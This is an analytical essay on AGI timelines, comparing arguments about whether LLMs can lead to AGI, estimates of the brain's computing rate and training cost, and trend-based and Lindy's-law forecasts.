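Byrnes's argument begins with a program that learns an Atari game over a million steps by changing its weights. Suppose a transformer watches the whole process and learns to predict each move. Its weights are then frozen, as an LLM's normally are after training. To continue the imitation, it would have to reproduce with fixed weights what the program achieved by changing its weights a million times. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could search through all possible algorithms until it found the program's learning rule, but a transformer can represent only what a pass through its layers can compute. Byrnes accepts that this includes imitating a few steps of a different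 large learning algorithm, but doubts that it includes running one for millions of steps. He therefore thinks an LLM can imitate someone who has already spent a month learning a branch of mathematics, but not the process of creating a new branch over years.

In the comments, Byrnes proposes training an LLM on data with linear algebra and everything that depends on it removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that it could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. Nearly every sentence in such a book relates one unfamiliar concept to another. A student would spend weeks on it, and her brain would change as she learned, while the model would process the book with the same weights every time it produced a token.

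One commenter replied that the model can write things down. A transformer with 100 layers can perform at most 100 steps in sequence before it produces a token, but if it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, up to a million layer steps can build on one another. The model also stores intermediate results for everything it has read, and these might serve much the same purpose as updated weights. Reinforcement learning could train it to write explanations that suit its own way of processing text. Byrnes answered that such notes only make the textbook longer, and that the model must still make sense of the relevant part in a single pass. The notes also carry limited information, since each token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, however complex the computation that produced it. The commenter became slightly less confident but still thought this kind of continual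 learning was plausible. They added that automating AI research might not require learning as deep as that needed to invent linear algebra, because models already know the statistics and computer science the research depends on.

Byrnes's argument about imitation is convincing, since it is hard to see why training a model to predict what learners write would give it their capacity to learn. But this doesn't rule out LLMs as a route to AGI, because developers also use reinforcement learning and can change the design. The observations he cites also don't show that LLMs can't learn new concepts, because we would expect the same observations if LLMs learned them slowly and badly. He notes that AI companies spend billions of dollars on training data, that models fall back on familiar concepts when they work on something very new, and that they struggle with large private codebases unlike anything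 on the internet.

Ordinary benchmarks are unlikely to show which of these possibilities is right. When a commenter mentioned programming tasks that take people eight hours, Byrnes replied that someone who had read 2 billion lines of code, which would take about a century without sleep, could do them without learning anything. He could likewise explain GPT-6 Astra's success on unfamiliar games as a new combination of things the model already knew. The linear algebra experiment, which nobody had run when he proposed it, would be much more informative because it controls what the model knows beforehand.

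Another possibility is to let an LLM's weights change while people use it. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares current models, which lose everything new when a conversation ends, to people with a form of amnesia, but argues that methods for updating the weights may be closer than researchers commonly assume. One reply to Byrnes describes a method that Sakana AI, a Japanese company, published in February 2026. The method trains a second network to read a document and immediately produce a small set of changes to an LLM's weights, which would normally take a separate round of training. Byrnes does not count this as real continual learning. By his definition, a method has to let new understanding build on earlier new understanding for a very long time, and storing a document quickly achieves much less.

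Byrnes expects somebody to invent a program that learns continually, made of ordinary code that changes weights, but he doubts it will be an LLM. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, quotes him as believing that developers cannot modify the later stages of LLM training into real continual learning, and wonders whether he has a good reason. Byrnes presents this as something he happens to believe, but the irrelevance view depends on it. If the program turns out to be a large transformer with a better rule for updating its weights, then most of today's methods and data centres will have contributed to AGI.

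Leading figures in the industry disagree about how hard continual learning is to achieve. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Sutskever agreed with Patel that the lack of it is a major bottleneck. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said there is some evidence that the problem is less difficult than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

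### Originating an idea and copying it

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 written debate with fellow AI safety researcher Abram Demski, Benson-Tilsen argues that the ability to originate ideas is what matters for AGI. A person originates an idea when it arises in their own thinking instead of being taken from someone else, even if other people have already had it. Children, he says, mostly work out for themselves what chairs are and later attach the word "chair" to the concept. He thinks LLMs take over concepts from people who have already done that work.

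This is why he treats benchmark success as weak evidence. When an AI system does something impressive, people conclude that it is more intelligent than they had thought. Benson-Tilsen says they should also conclude that the task required less general intelligence than they had thought. Put in terms of probability, a success multiplies the odds that a system has general intelligence by

P(success | general intelligence) / P(success | no general intelligence)

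Suppose a generally intelligent system would pass a test 90% of the time. If other systems would pass only 1% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that a system is generally intelligent by 90. If other systems can pass 60% of the time by recombining what people have written, a pass multiplies those odds by only 1.5. Much of the disagreement about benchmarks is about how often a system without general intelligence would pass, which nobody can measure directly.

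He gives two reasons to think that current training leaves out the process of discovery. First, text mostly contains the results of thinking. Mathematicians publish tidy proofs, and even the few who wrote about how they worked, such as George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard, could not have recorded the many half-formed attempts that their minds discarded. Second, training mostly rewards short tasks. Evolution, by contrast, could favour a small genetic change that improved someone's thinking only after twenty years, because it selected on whole lives.

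Byrnes's example of origination is the grammatical language that deaf children in Nicaragua created among themselves without having grown up with one. An LLM trained on no grammatical language would not begin to produce one. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the children badly needed to communicate and a program that predicts text has no such need. But the example still shows people producing a complex system of ideas that was not in their environment.

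Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen differ about what remains to be discovered. Byrnes expects general intelligence to have a fairly simple core. Benson-Tilsen thinks it probably takes several algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through a very long and varied search, and that people have found few of them. He allows that every component of the first AGI might use deep learning, but he considers this about as uninformative as the fact that AGI will be a computer program. Such an AGI would sit near the middle of Alexander's family tree even though LLMs would have contributed almost nothing to the hardest part of making it.

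Demski accepts much of this. He found LLMs excellent at explaining category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, until he asked questions that differed from those in textbooks. They also gave him proofs that subtly assumed the conclusion. But he suspected that these failures came partly from training the models to satisfy users, and he doubted that they revealed a limit of deep learning. He argues that developers have already raised the limit on what models can do twice. A model that only predicts text can at best do what people can write in quantity. Training on human ratings raises the limit to what people can recognise as good, and automatic checking raises it to whatever a program can verify, which may be well beyond human ability.

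Demski also cites the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on roughly as much language as a child encounters, at most about 100 million words. Modified transformers reached about the level of GPT-2. Benson-Tilsen replied that this sounded much worse than current models. Demski's point was that even this result should have been impossible if, as he once believed, transformers needed vast amounts of data because they could not form human-like concepts. He is right that the result counts against a fixed limit, but GPT-2 was a weak model, so the contest shows little about whether the same approach could produce an expert.

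They had a similar disagreement about an experiment in which researchers trained a model on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function. The model could sometimes write the function's code, although that training included no code for it. Demski took this as a small sign that LLMs can learn concepts by induction. Benson-Tilsen thought the model had only attached a new label to ideas it already had. Demski thought this resembled redefining creativity after each success to mean whatever machines could not yet do. He describes their disagreement as being about whether LLMs have a little fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about new things) or none. If they have a little, developers may be able to increase it, and the criticism becomes one about inefficiency. Benson-Tilsen's argument requires the amount to be zero, or so close to zero that ordinary improvements will not help.

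Results since the debate make zero harder to defend. Claude Opus 4.6 solved an open problem that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had worked on for several weeks. Knuth called the result an advance in "creative problem solving" and said he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI (quoted in Willison 2026). METR's *Q* (2026), a note on whether AI has accelerated discovery, finds that LLMs have made new discoveries in many fields. The rate of public discoveries has risen sharply for software vulnerabilities and somewhat for mathematical results, though METR warns that mathematical results are hard to measure. Discoveries of optimisations have not accelerated dramatically, which is surprising because a program can usually check whether an optimisation works.

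Solving a problem someone else has stated is still different from inventing a concept that other people find worth using. In his discussion of continual learning, Byrnes says mathematicians seem to agree that LLMs have not produced useful new conceptual frames. A clear counterexample would be a definition or theory that a model produced and mathematicians then adopted in their own work. This would be harder to explain as recombination than another solved problem, even a very difficult one.

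### Critics who keep more of deep learning

The best-known public critics of LLMs would all keep trained neural networks in some role. LeCun's alternative to LLMs is a world model, a network that learns to predict what will happen next in its surroundings and how its actions would change them. In his 2022 proposal, the network predicts a compact description of the next moment instead of every pixel, because most details of a scene are unpredictable and irrelevant. An AI system could then plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions.

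LeCun has also argued that a model which writes one token after another is bound to go astray. If each token has a probability *e* of being a fatal mistake, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens contains none is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

With *e* at 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being sound, and one of 10,000 tokens has about a 1 in 22,000 chance. This would be a real inability if mistakes were independent and impossible to repair, as the formula assumes, but reasoning models often notice a mistake and go back. Their success with very long reasoning is strong evidence against this argument. This evidence does not affect his case for world models, since a system that learns only from text may still have a poor grasp of physical events.

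To support this case, LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has received about 10¹⁴ bytes through the optic nerves, roughly as much data as the text used to train a large model. An obvious objection is that people who are blind from birth are just as intelligent. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the claim, which other critics of LLMs rely on, that children learn from little data, because children use a lot of data if visual input counts.

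Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, wants AI systems to learn from their own experience throughout their lives. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with Sutton and the researcher Khurram Javed, he says all learning is continual, and people needed a special term for it only after the field began to use the word "learning" strangely. Sutton and Javed are aiming for a mind with a trillion parameters that never stops learning, stays coherent and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as the human brain uses. A single H100 chip can draw 700 watts. The power target is a goal for efficiency, and a system could be generally intelligent without meeting it.

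Sutton's complaint that deep networks stop learning has experimental support. In a 2024 study by him and colleagues, ordinary networks learned to tell two kinds of picture apart, then two other kinds, and so on. Their accuracy fell from as much as 89% on early tasks to 77% on the two-thousandth. However, the networks kept their ability to learn when the researchers continually reset a small number of little-used units to random values. This points towards the intermediate view, because the repair was small and the repaired network still learned by following gradients. Sutton's deeper objection to imitation is that a model predicting text has no goal in the world and gets no feedback on whether what it wrote was true. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks addresses part of this objection, but only where a program can supply the consequences of what the model writes.

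François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, thinks AI systems acquire skills too inefficiently. In 2019 he proposed measuring intelligence by how well a system learns new tasks relative to the knowledge and experience it starts with. By this measure, a system with enough practice can be skilled at something without being intelligent. He favours combining deep learning with a search for short programs that explain a few examples. He partly changed his mind about LLMs in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 did well on the first ARC test. He acknowledged that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier models could not. Astra's performance on the games in the third test is harder to reconcile with his view, because it needed fewer actions than people did. He can still answer that Astra came to those games with vastly more experience than any human player. But his criticism is then only about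 efficiency, and it gives no reason why enough experience should not eventually produce a system that can do nearly any job.

Marcus argues that neural networks do not reliably learn rules that hold in every case, such as a way to add numbers of any length, and that AI systems therefore also need explicit symbols and rules. Demski grants something similar in his debate with Benson-Tilsen. He says even a transformer many times larger than the brain would fail to match brackets nested beyond a certain depth, whereas a person could continue with some effort. But an LLM can write and run a short program that matches the brackets. Marcus sees this kind of tool use as support for his long-standing case for hybrid systems. He has a point, but tool use also means developers have already begun to add the explicit symbols and rules without giving up LLMs.

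Sutskever's criticism carries weight partly because he was a leading advocate of scaling and did so much to make large models succeed. He now says they generalise much worse than people do. On Patel's podcast he compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who does nearly as well after 100 hours. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks current models resemble the first. He also described models that fix one bug by introducing another, then bring back the first when someone complains. He did not say that large networks were useless, but he concluded that the field had returned to a period in which new ideas matter more than scale. He declined to describe the method he has in mind, so outsiders cannot tell how far it departs from deep learning.

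## How much computing power and research a new method would need

If AGI needs an undiscovered method, the effect of chip limits depends on how much hardware that method would use. Byrnes gives an unusually low estimate in *Foom & Doom 1*. He guesses that roughly one consumer gaming GPU will be enough to train human-level AGI from random starting weights, and to run it at human speed. He expects training to take a thousandth of the compute that developers were using to train LLMs in 2022. He is comparing it with GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so his estimate is about 2 × 10²² FLOP. He also expects very little research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years, between the new method's first impressive result and superintelligence.

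He bases the hardware figure largely on his opinions about what the brain computes and how. Others who start from the brain get very different figures.

### Estimating the brain's computing rate

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, tried to estimate a computing rate that would be enough to do whatever the brain does. He did the work at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and consulted more than 30 experts. He compares the task to looking at an old bridge to find out whether you have enough bricks to build another. The old bridge can show you that a certain number is enough, but somebody might manage with far fewer.

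The method he trusts most counts signals between cells. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections called synapses, and each neuron fires roughly 0.1 to 1 times a second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal on the cell that receives it:

(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × (0.1 to 1 signals per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the peak speed of a single H100 chip, is more likely than not to be enough. He gives a less than 10% chance that the task requires more than 10²¹.

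The number of FLOP per signal is the least certain of the three factors. Neuroscientists can't reliably measure how a neuron in a behaving animal turns its inputs into outputs, so nobody knows how much detail a model can leave out. One very detailed deep-network model of a neuron would imply about 10²¹ FLOP per second for the whole brain, but many neurons may be redundant, which would make modelling each one unnecessary. Carlsmith also assumes that learning fits within the same compute budget, and not all of the experts he consulted agreed.

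A second method estimates the computation needed to imitate one part of the brain, then scales up to the whole. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, does the equivalent of 10⁹ calculations a second. The whole brain is 10³ to 10⁶ times larger, depending on whether one scales by weight, energy use or number of cells, which gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second. But Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion. Recent deep networks that predict its actual output use 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which would put the brain at 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. The two retina estimates differ by a factor of at least 10,000, and Carlsmith treats these figures as weak evidence.

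Physics also limits how much a brain can compute, because erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. At body temperature, a brain using 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. The true figure is probably far lower, since the brain spends much of its energy on work other than calculation, such as moving signals along nerve fibres.

Byrnes's estimate in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) is near the bottom of Carlsmith's main range. He takes the lower count of synapses and one FLOP per signal. He then allows a further reduction of perhaps 100 times, because a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm could write it directly for a chip without simulating neurons. He says he is not justifying this reduction. He ends with 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which he considers a very conservative upper bound.

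His best illustration of the further reduction comes from video games. The Super Nintendo, a 1990 console, ran at about 3 megahertz. In 2011 a programmer who wanted to reproduce its hardware perfectly struggled to do so on a 3-gigahertz PC, 1,000 times faster. Yet cruder programs had run the same games well enough on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Simulating a machine can therefore take far more computing power than doing its job, but we can't infer from this example how large the reduction would be for a brain, whose job nobody can yet describe precisely.

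Byrnes gave a 75% chance that a PC with one RTX 4090, a gaming card sold since 2022, could run a human-level AGI at human speed. The card does about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. By "human-level" he means as good at science as John von Neumann, one of the greatest mathematicians of the last century. His estimate is for about three years after the method becomes widely known, not for the first AGI. At the time, the median forecast from 108 people on the prediction site Metaculus was thousands of times higher, at 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, for an AI system five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes notes that the Metaculus question required much less ability, and that a very large LLM might meet its requirements by brute force.

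Memory may be a tighter limit than arithmetic. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of learned information. He raised this to 100 after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, a man who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The RTX 4090 can read a trillion bytes a second, so it could go through 10 gigabytes a hundred times a second but 100 gigabytes only ten times. Its memory also holds only 24 gigabytes, so the larger estimate would not fit.

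One commenter objected that a GPU reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies full grids of numbers, while most possible connections in the brain don't exist. Filling the gaps with zeros would raise the requirement to about 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and a model with 10¹⁴ synapses would need the memory speed of about 100 GPUs. Byrnes replied that the brain does not seem to get more thinking out of each FLOP than GPT-3 does, but he based this on treating one pass through GPT-3 as roughly equal to one human thought, which is too loose a comparison to settle the point. If the commenter is right about memory speed, the estimate rises from one gaming GPU to about a hundred, which a university department could still buy.

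### From running a mind to training one

These estimates concern a finished system. Carlsmith stresses that creating one is a substantial further problem. The simplest way to estimate training compute is to let the machine have as much experience as a person who has grown up. Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

10¹⁵ × 6.3 × 10⁸ ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP

Outside estimates of the compute used for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, are about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 800 times what the brain-like system would need. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1*, who assumed half as much compute for a human lifetime, estimated the cost at about $200,000 in 2025 and expected it to fall to $30,000 within five years.

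It is right to count all twenty years of a person's learning. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* makes this point about driving. A teenager's thirty hours of learning to drive come after nearly two decades of learning how the world works.

The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions. The figures in the last column are for chips running at 40% of their peak speed, as in the earlier training run example.

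| Assumption | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 | Time on 1,000 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain does 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | 6 × 10²² | 8,000 times less | 2 days |
| Brain does 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10²³ | 800 times less | 18 days |
| Brain does 10¹⁷ (estimate 100 times too low) | 6 × 10²⁵ | 8 times less | 5 years |
| Brain does 10¹⁵, but the method is 1,000 times less efficient | 6 × 10²⁶ | Slightly more | 50 years |
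| Developers must repeat evolution's work | About 10⁴¹ | 200 trillion times more | Never |

If the brain estimate is 100 times too low, a developer needs about 100,000 chips to finish in 18 days. Large companies have that many, but no small group could hide them. So inspectors may be able to find the project if the computing rate needed is at the top of Carlsmith's main range, but perhaps not if it is near the middle.

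The last row comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 work on AI timelines, also at Open Philanthropy. She multiplied a rough estimate of the number of animals alive at any time by the computing rate of a worm's nervous system and by about a billion years. Nobody could repeat all of that computation, but few people think it would be necessary. Evolution relied on random changes, selected mainly by whether animals had offspring, while engineers can calculate which change would help and copy what already works. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued for giving some weight both to figures near a human lifetime's computation and to figures near evolution's, but less to the latter because evolution was so inefficient. Even the midpoint between them on a logarithmic scale, about 2 × 10³², is several hundred thousand times more than Grok 4 used. If a brain-like AGI required even a small share of evolution's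 computation, developers therefore couldn't build it unless they found a method that needed less, such as training on human text.

Byrnes thinks evolution added little enough that a small team could work it out by trial and error. Raising a baby to be a competent engineer of 20 takes about 20 times as much computation as one year of the engineer's work. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* he compares this with a projection by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, that the same ratio for AI might be several hundred million. Byrnes has no detailed explanation for the difference, beyond saying that different algorithms are different. At 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a ratio of 20 gives the 6 × 10²² FLOP in the first row of the table. A ratio of 300 million gives about 10³⁰ FLOP, or 2,000 times as much as it took to train Grok 4. The choice of ratio changes the answer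 by seven orders of magnitude, while Carlsmith's main range for the brain covers only four.

Training on a single gaming card is a stronger claim than it may appear, because a card that runs a brain at human speed needs twenty years to go through twenty years of experience. Byrnes says one card might take many months, but he expects researchers to use about ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks. He assumes that training will be at least 100 times faster than human development because the machine runs faster than a brain, has many experiences in parallel and avoids various human inefficiencies. Having experiences in parallel shortens training but doesn't reduce the total computation. For one card to be enough, either the brain's computation rate must be well below 10¹⁴ operations per second or the machine must need much less than twenty years of experience.

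Some people think developers could get much of the brain's efficiency within deep learning. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes that brains learn from few examples because they are extremely large networks trained on small, varied datasets, and that developers should train artificial networks the same way. The commenter who raised the problem of sparse connections has a similar explanation. He estimates that lifetime training of the brain's language areas takes 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP, which is 30 to 300 times less than the 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3. That saving would be large but smaller than Byrnes expects, and the larger networks would need more memory.

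### The laptop dispute

Participants in the LessWrong exchange separately argued about Scholl's claim that it is probably possible in principle to train a superintelligence on a laptop. One participant gave rough speeds of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a powerful future laptop, 10²⁰ for a large AI cluster today and 10²³ for a future cluster, and did not consider even the largest of these gaps that extreme. They argued that anyone confident that a data centre could train a superintelligence should mostly expect that a laptop could too, unless they have a detailed reason to think otherwise.

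The brain estimates provide such a reason, though not a conclusive one. The laptop could do about 3 × 10²² FLOP in a year, and the present cluster could do the same in about five minutes. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the brain, training one human-level mind would take the laptop twenty years and the cluster less than two hours. To finish in a year, the laptop would need a method at least twenty times more efficient than the brain is on that estimate, and the result would still only be human-level. It is therefore consistent to think that the cluster is more than enough and the laptop is not.

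Another participant doubted that anyone could go from random weights to superintelligence on a laptop, because evolution had already done much of the brain's learning. They thought someone could more plausibly combine components that others had already trained, with a few weeks or months of further training on the laptop. A third participant said that the claim stretches the meaning of either "train" or "laptop", since reinforcement learning on very hard problems takes an enormous number of attempts, each requiring a lot of computing power. This is a good objection if superintelligence comes from something like current methods, but Scholl does not assume that it will.

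Scholl's phrase "in principle" also leaves the date open. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligence, has said he wouldn't be surprised if people eventually found a way to run AGI on a 1995 home computer. He added that he didn't know whether getting fairly close to that would take closer to a hundred years or a thousand. Someone could agree with him and still think limits on data centres would work for decades.

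### The work between a first success and superintelligence

Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years covers the work from when the new method first does something clearly relevant to AGI that LLMs can't do, such as helping with research in a way they could not, to when the system can figure things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. It excludes inventing the method, which he expects to be hard. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, in which, by his reading, crossing the same gap takes millions of person-years. He thinks crossing it with the new method would take two years at most, and that a single training run might even be enough.

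Byrnes expects the gap to be small because of how the new method would learn. LLMs became useful early by imitating human writing. A brain-like system would have to develop its own understanding, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go without human games. He thinks any obstacle that could keep such a system below superintelligence would also keep it from doing anything impressive. Once it reached human level, researchers could give it more neurons, run it faster or copy it. If they got stuck on a detail, they could search perhaps 100,000 neuroscience papers for the answer.

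In a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says he expects a weaker version of any new method to come first, probably in combination with LLMs. He expects that, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. He thinks a method can take a long time to develop even if its central idea is simple. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, but reaching their present ability took many years of research and engineering.

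Greenblatt thinks the slow part would be getting from a method about 1,000 times less efficient than the brain to one that matches it. In the example above, a factor of 1,000 raises training compute from 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than the estimate for Grok 4. The method could then need one of the world's larger clusters when it first worked, but only a few racks of chips several years later. Greenblatt also disputes the lesson Byrnes draws from Go. He estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one took 30 to 300 times more compute. He expects smaller gains for future AI systems near the top of the human range, about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability for each tenfold increase in compute. If that rate held over the whole distance, compute would have to increase about 40,000-fold.

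The history of AI supports his expectation that large machines will get there first. Rogers (2026) quotes Sutton's 2019 conclusion that general methods using more computation have proved the most effective "by a large margin". Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Rogers distinguishes a hard reading, that scale is all you need, from a softer one, that methods relying on human knowledge have tended to lose to methods relying on computation. The softer reading fits Byrnes's proposal too, since a brain-like algorithm would be a general method that improved with more computing power. Sutton's conclusion makes it likely that whoever has the most chips will get the best results from a new method, but it doesn't show how many chips the method would need to become dangerous.

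Another commenter argued that because evolution keeps a change only if it helps, the brain's algorithm is probably a collection of improvements that were each useful on their own. There might be twenty, and researchers who had found a few of them could have an expensive or mediocre AGI for years. Somebody replied that people copying a steam engine piece by piece may find that nothing works until they add the last part, even though inventors developed the engine through simpler machines that did work. AGI research could go the same way, but only if researchers copied the brain's parts in an unlucky order and found no other use for them along the way.

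Byrnes rejected Greenblatt's idea of mixing the new method with imitation. He argued that a person who automatically repeated whatever someone else said would understand less. He added that his estimate starts only when the method does something LLMs can't, so it would not apply while the mixture was no better than an LLM. This makes the estimate easier to defend but less informative. As LLMs improve, the starting point moves closer to superintelligence, so the remaining work could shrink even if the new method became no easier to develop.

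Greenblatt has put the chance of the extreme case at about 3%. In that case, a small team with the equivalent of fewer than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has built powerful AI and without a deliberate slowdown elsewhere. Byrnes allows up to two years, so the 3% is not Greenblatt's probability for Byrnes's whole view.

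### Finding a method and using it

Byrnes's hardware estimates are for a method that researchers already understand and have had time to improve, so we can't use them to estimate how much computing power and research it will take to find that method.

The computing needed to find a new method depends on whether small tests are informative. Suppose the finished method needs 6 × 10²³ FLOP and researchers have to try 1,000 ideas. If they can test each idea at a thousandth of full size, all the tests together use as much computing as one final run. If they can judge ideas only at full size, the tests use 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as much as Grok 4. Byrnes expects small tests to be enough, because he thinks progress toward AGI will come from researchers who work with toy models and publish what they find. The biggest improvements in deep learning relied on large experiments, which is evidence that full-size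 tests are needed. But those improvements came from methods that themselves depend on scale, and Byrnes argues that the pattern would not carry over to a brain-like algorithm.

The computing power needed to run a finished system matters as well. Byrnes points out in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that even if only a few closely watched organisations have the resources to train an AGI, somebody will eventually leak the trained weights. Anyone with enough hardware could then run the system, and changing its behaviour through further training would take far less computing power than the original training. If he is right that a gaming PC can run an AGI, the large amount of computing power needed for training protects the public only until the first leak.

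## From each view to a date and to warning signs

People who expect current methods to lead to AGI can at least extend existing trends. Those who expect it to come from a different kind of learning program have to guess how long the search will take, from little more than the dates of earlier discoveries and their own sense of how much is missing. Estimates of the hardware such a program would need don't show when someone will discover it.

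### Extending a trend

The AI Futures Project starts its forecast with a milestone short of AGI, the Automated Coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project uses "AGI" for a later and more demanding milestone, a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

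The AI Futures Project first made its forecasts by extending METR's time horizons. In a later update, it concedes that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. By a rough calculation, if the best models can now do tasks that take a person a week, and that length doubles every 3.6 months, they will reach tasks that take a working month in about 8 months, a working year in about 20 and ten working years in about 32. Two forecasters who agree on the trend can therefore differ by two years because they choose different horizons for an Automated Coder. Forecasters may also disagree about whether horizons will start to grow faster than exponentially, which can change the date even more.

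The project now prefers to extend coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the simple version of the method assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. If today's uplift is *u*, an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of *U*, and the uplift minus one doubles every *d* months, the wait is

*d* × log₂[(*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)] months

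Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, uses median estimates of 2 for today's uplift, 20 for an Automated Coder and five months for the doubling time. These imply 4.2 doublings, which would take about 21 months and put the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028 if we count from the summer of 2026.

These inputs are very uncertain. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound for today's uplift, based on a METR study whose figures METR considers too low. Starting from 1.04 adds more than four doublings and moves the date to 2030. The doubling time relies heavily on surveys of Anthropic's employees, whose estimates of their own uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, that is a doubling every two months. The project lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the newest model in the comparison was unusually good for its date, and Kokotajlo raised it to five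 partly because colleagues he respects thought progress was slower. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the wait would be only 15 months.

A third method extrapolates the leading developer's annualised revenue, which has so far grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The authors guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. All three methods give similar dates, which Kokotajlo found striking because he had guessed the inputs without working out the results. A sceptic might reasonably expect some agreement anyway, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. All three methods also extrapolate from the same recent boom in AI coding.

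In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. The later update shortened the project's forecasts slightly. A third author, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. He had lowered the model's figures of 70% and nearly 90% because they seemed too confident.

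All of these later forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The forecasters admit that they were unclear about this before, because their published notes implied that they were allowing for such slowdowns while some of them were explicitly assuming there would be none. Anyone who thinks a slowdown is likely should therefore expect a later date than the project gives.

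The forecasts assume that current methods suffice, so they can't settle whether that is true. The model's main input is effective compute, which combines training compute with improvements in method, and the model assumes that enough of it will produce an Automated Coder. Someone who holds the irrelevance view could even accept the mid-2028 date, as long as they denied that a company with no need for human programmers would soon have AGI.

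Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, has made a broader argument for expecting AGI soon. The compute used for AI has been growing about four times as fast as it did for most of the field's history. Each year, developers therefore test an unusually large share of the amounts of compute that AGI might need, which makes AGI unusually likely in any one year. Benson-Tilsen replies in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that the argument is valid only if everything AGI needs is growing at that pace. He thinks AGI also needs original thinking about what intelligence is. Such thinking grows much more slowly, because many new researchers work on scaling and varying existing ideas, and because some insights can come only after others.

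### Waiting for a discovery

Alexander estimates the wait for a new paradigm in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue to last. Suppose a method has reigned for *t* years and will reign for *T* years in total. If today is equally likely to be any point in that reign, the fraction *t*/*T* is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The method lasts at least *s* more years if that fraction is no greater than *t*/(*t* + *s*), so

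P(at least *s* more years) = *t* / (*t* + *s*)

The transformer has been dominant for nine years. Alexander therefore puts the chance of a replacement at 25% within three years and 50% within nine. The table extends his calculation to later percentiles and to neural networks as a whole.

| Method to replace | Years so far | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within | Chance within six years |
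|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years | 40% |
| Modern deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years | 27% |
| Neural networks | About 70 | 23 years | 70 years | 210 years | 8% |

Alexander concludes that needing a new paradigm is no reason to put AGI in the distant future. A 25% chance within three to five years is about as early as many people's forecasts for AGI from LLMs alone.

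The calculation assumes that today is a random point in the transformer's period of dominance. But today isn't random, because people are asking how long that dominance will last in response to the transformer's great success. It's unclear whether this success will shorten or extend the period, since the boom funds more research of every kind but also gives companies a reason to stay with what works.

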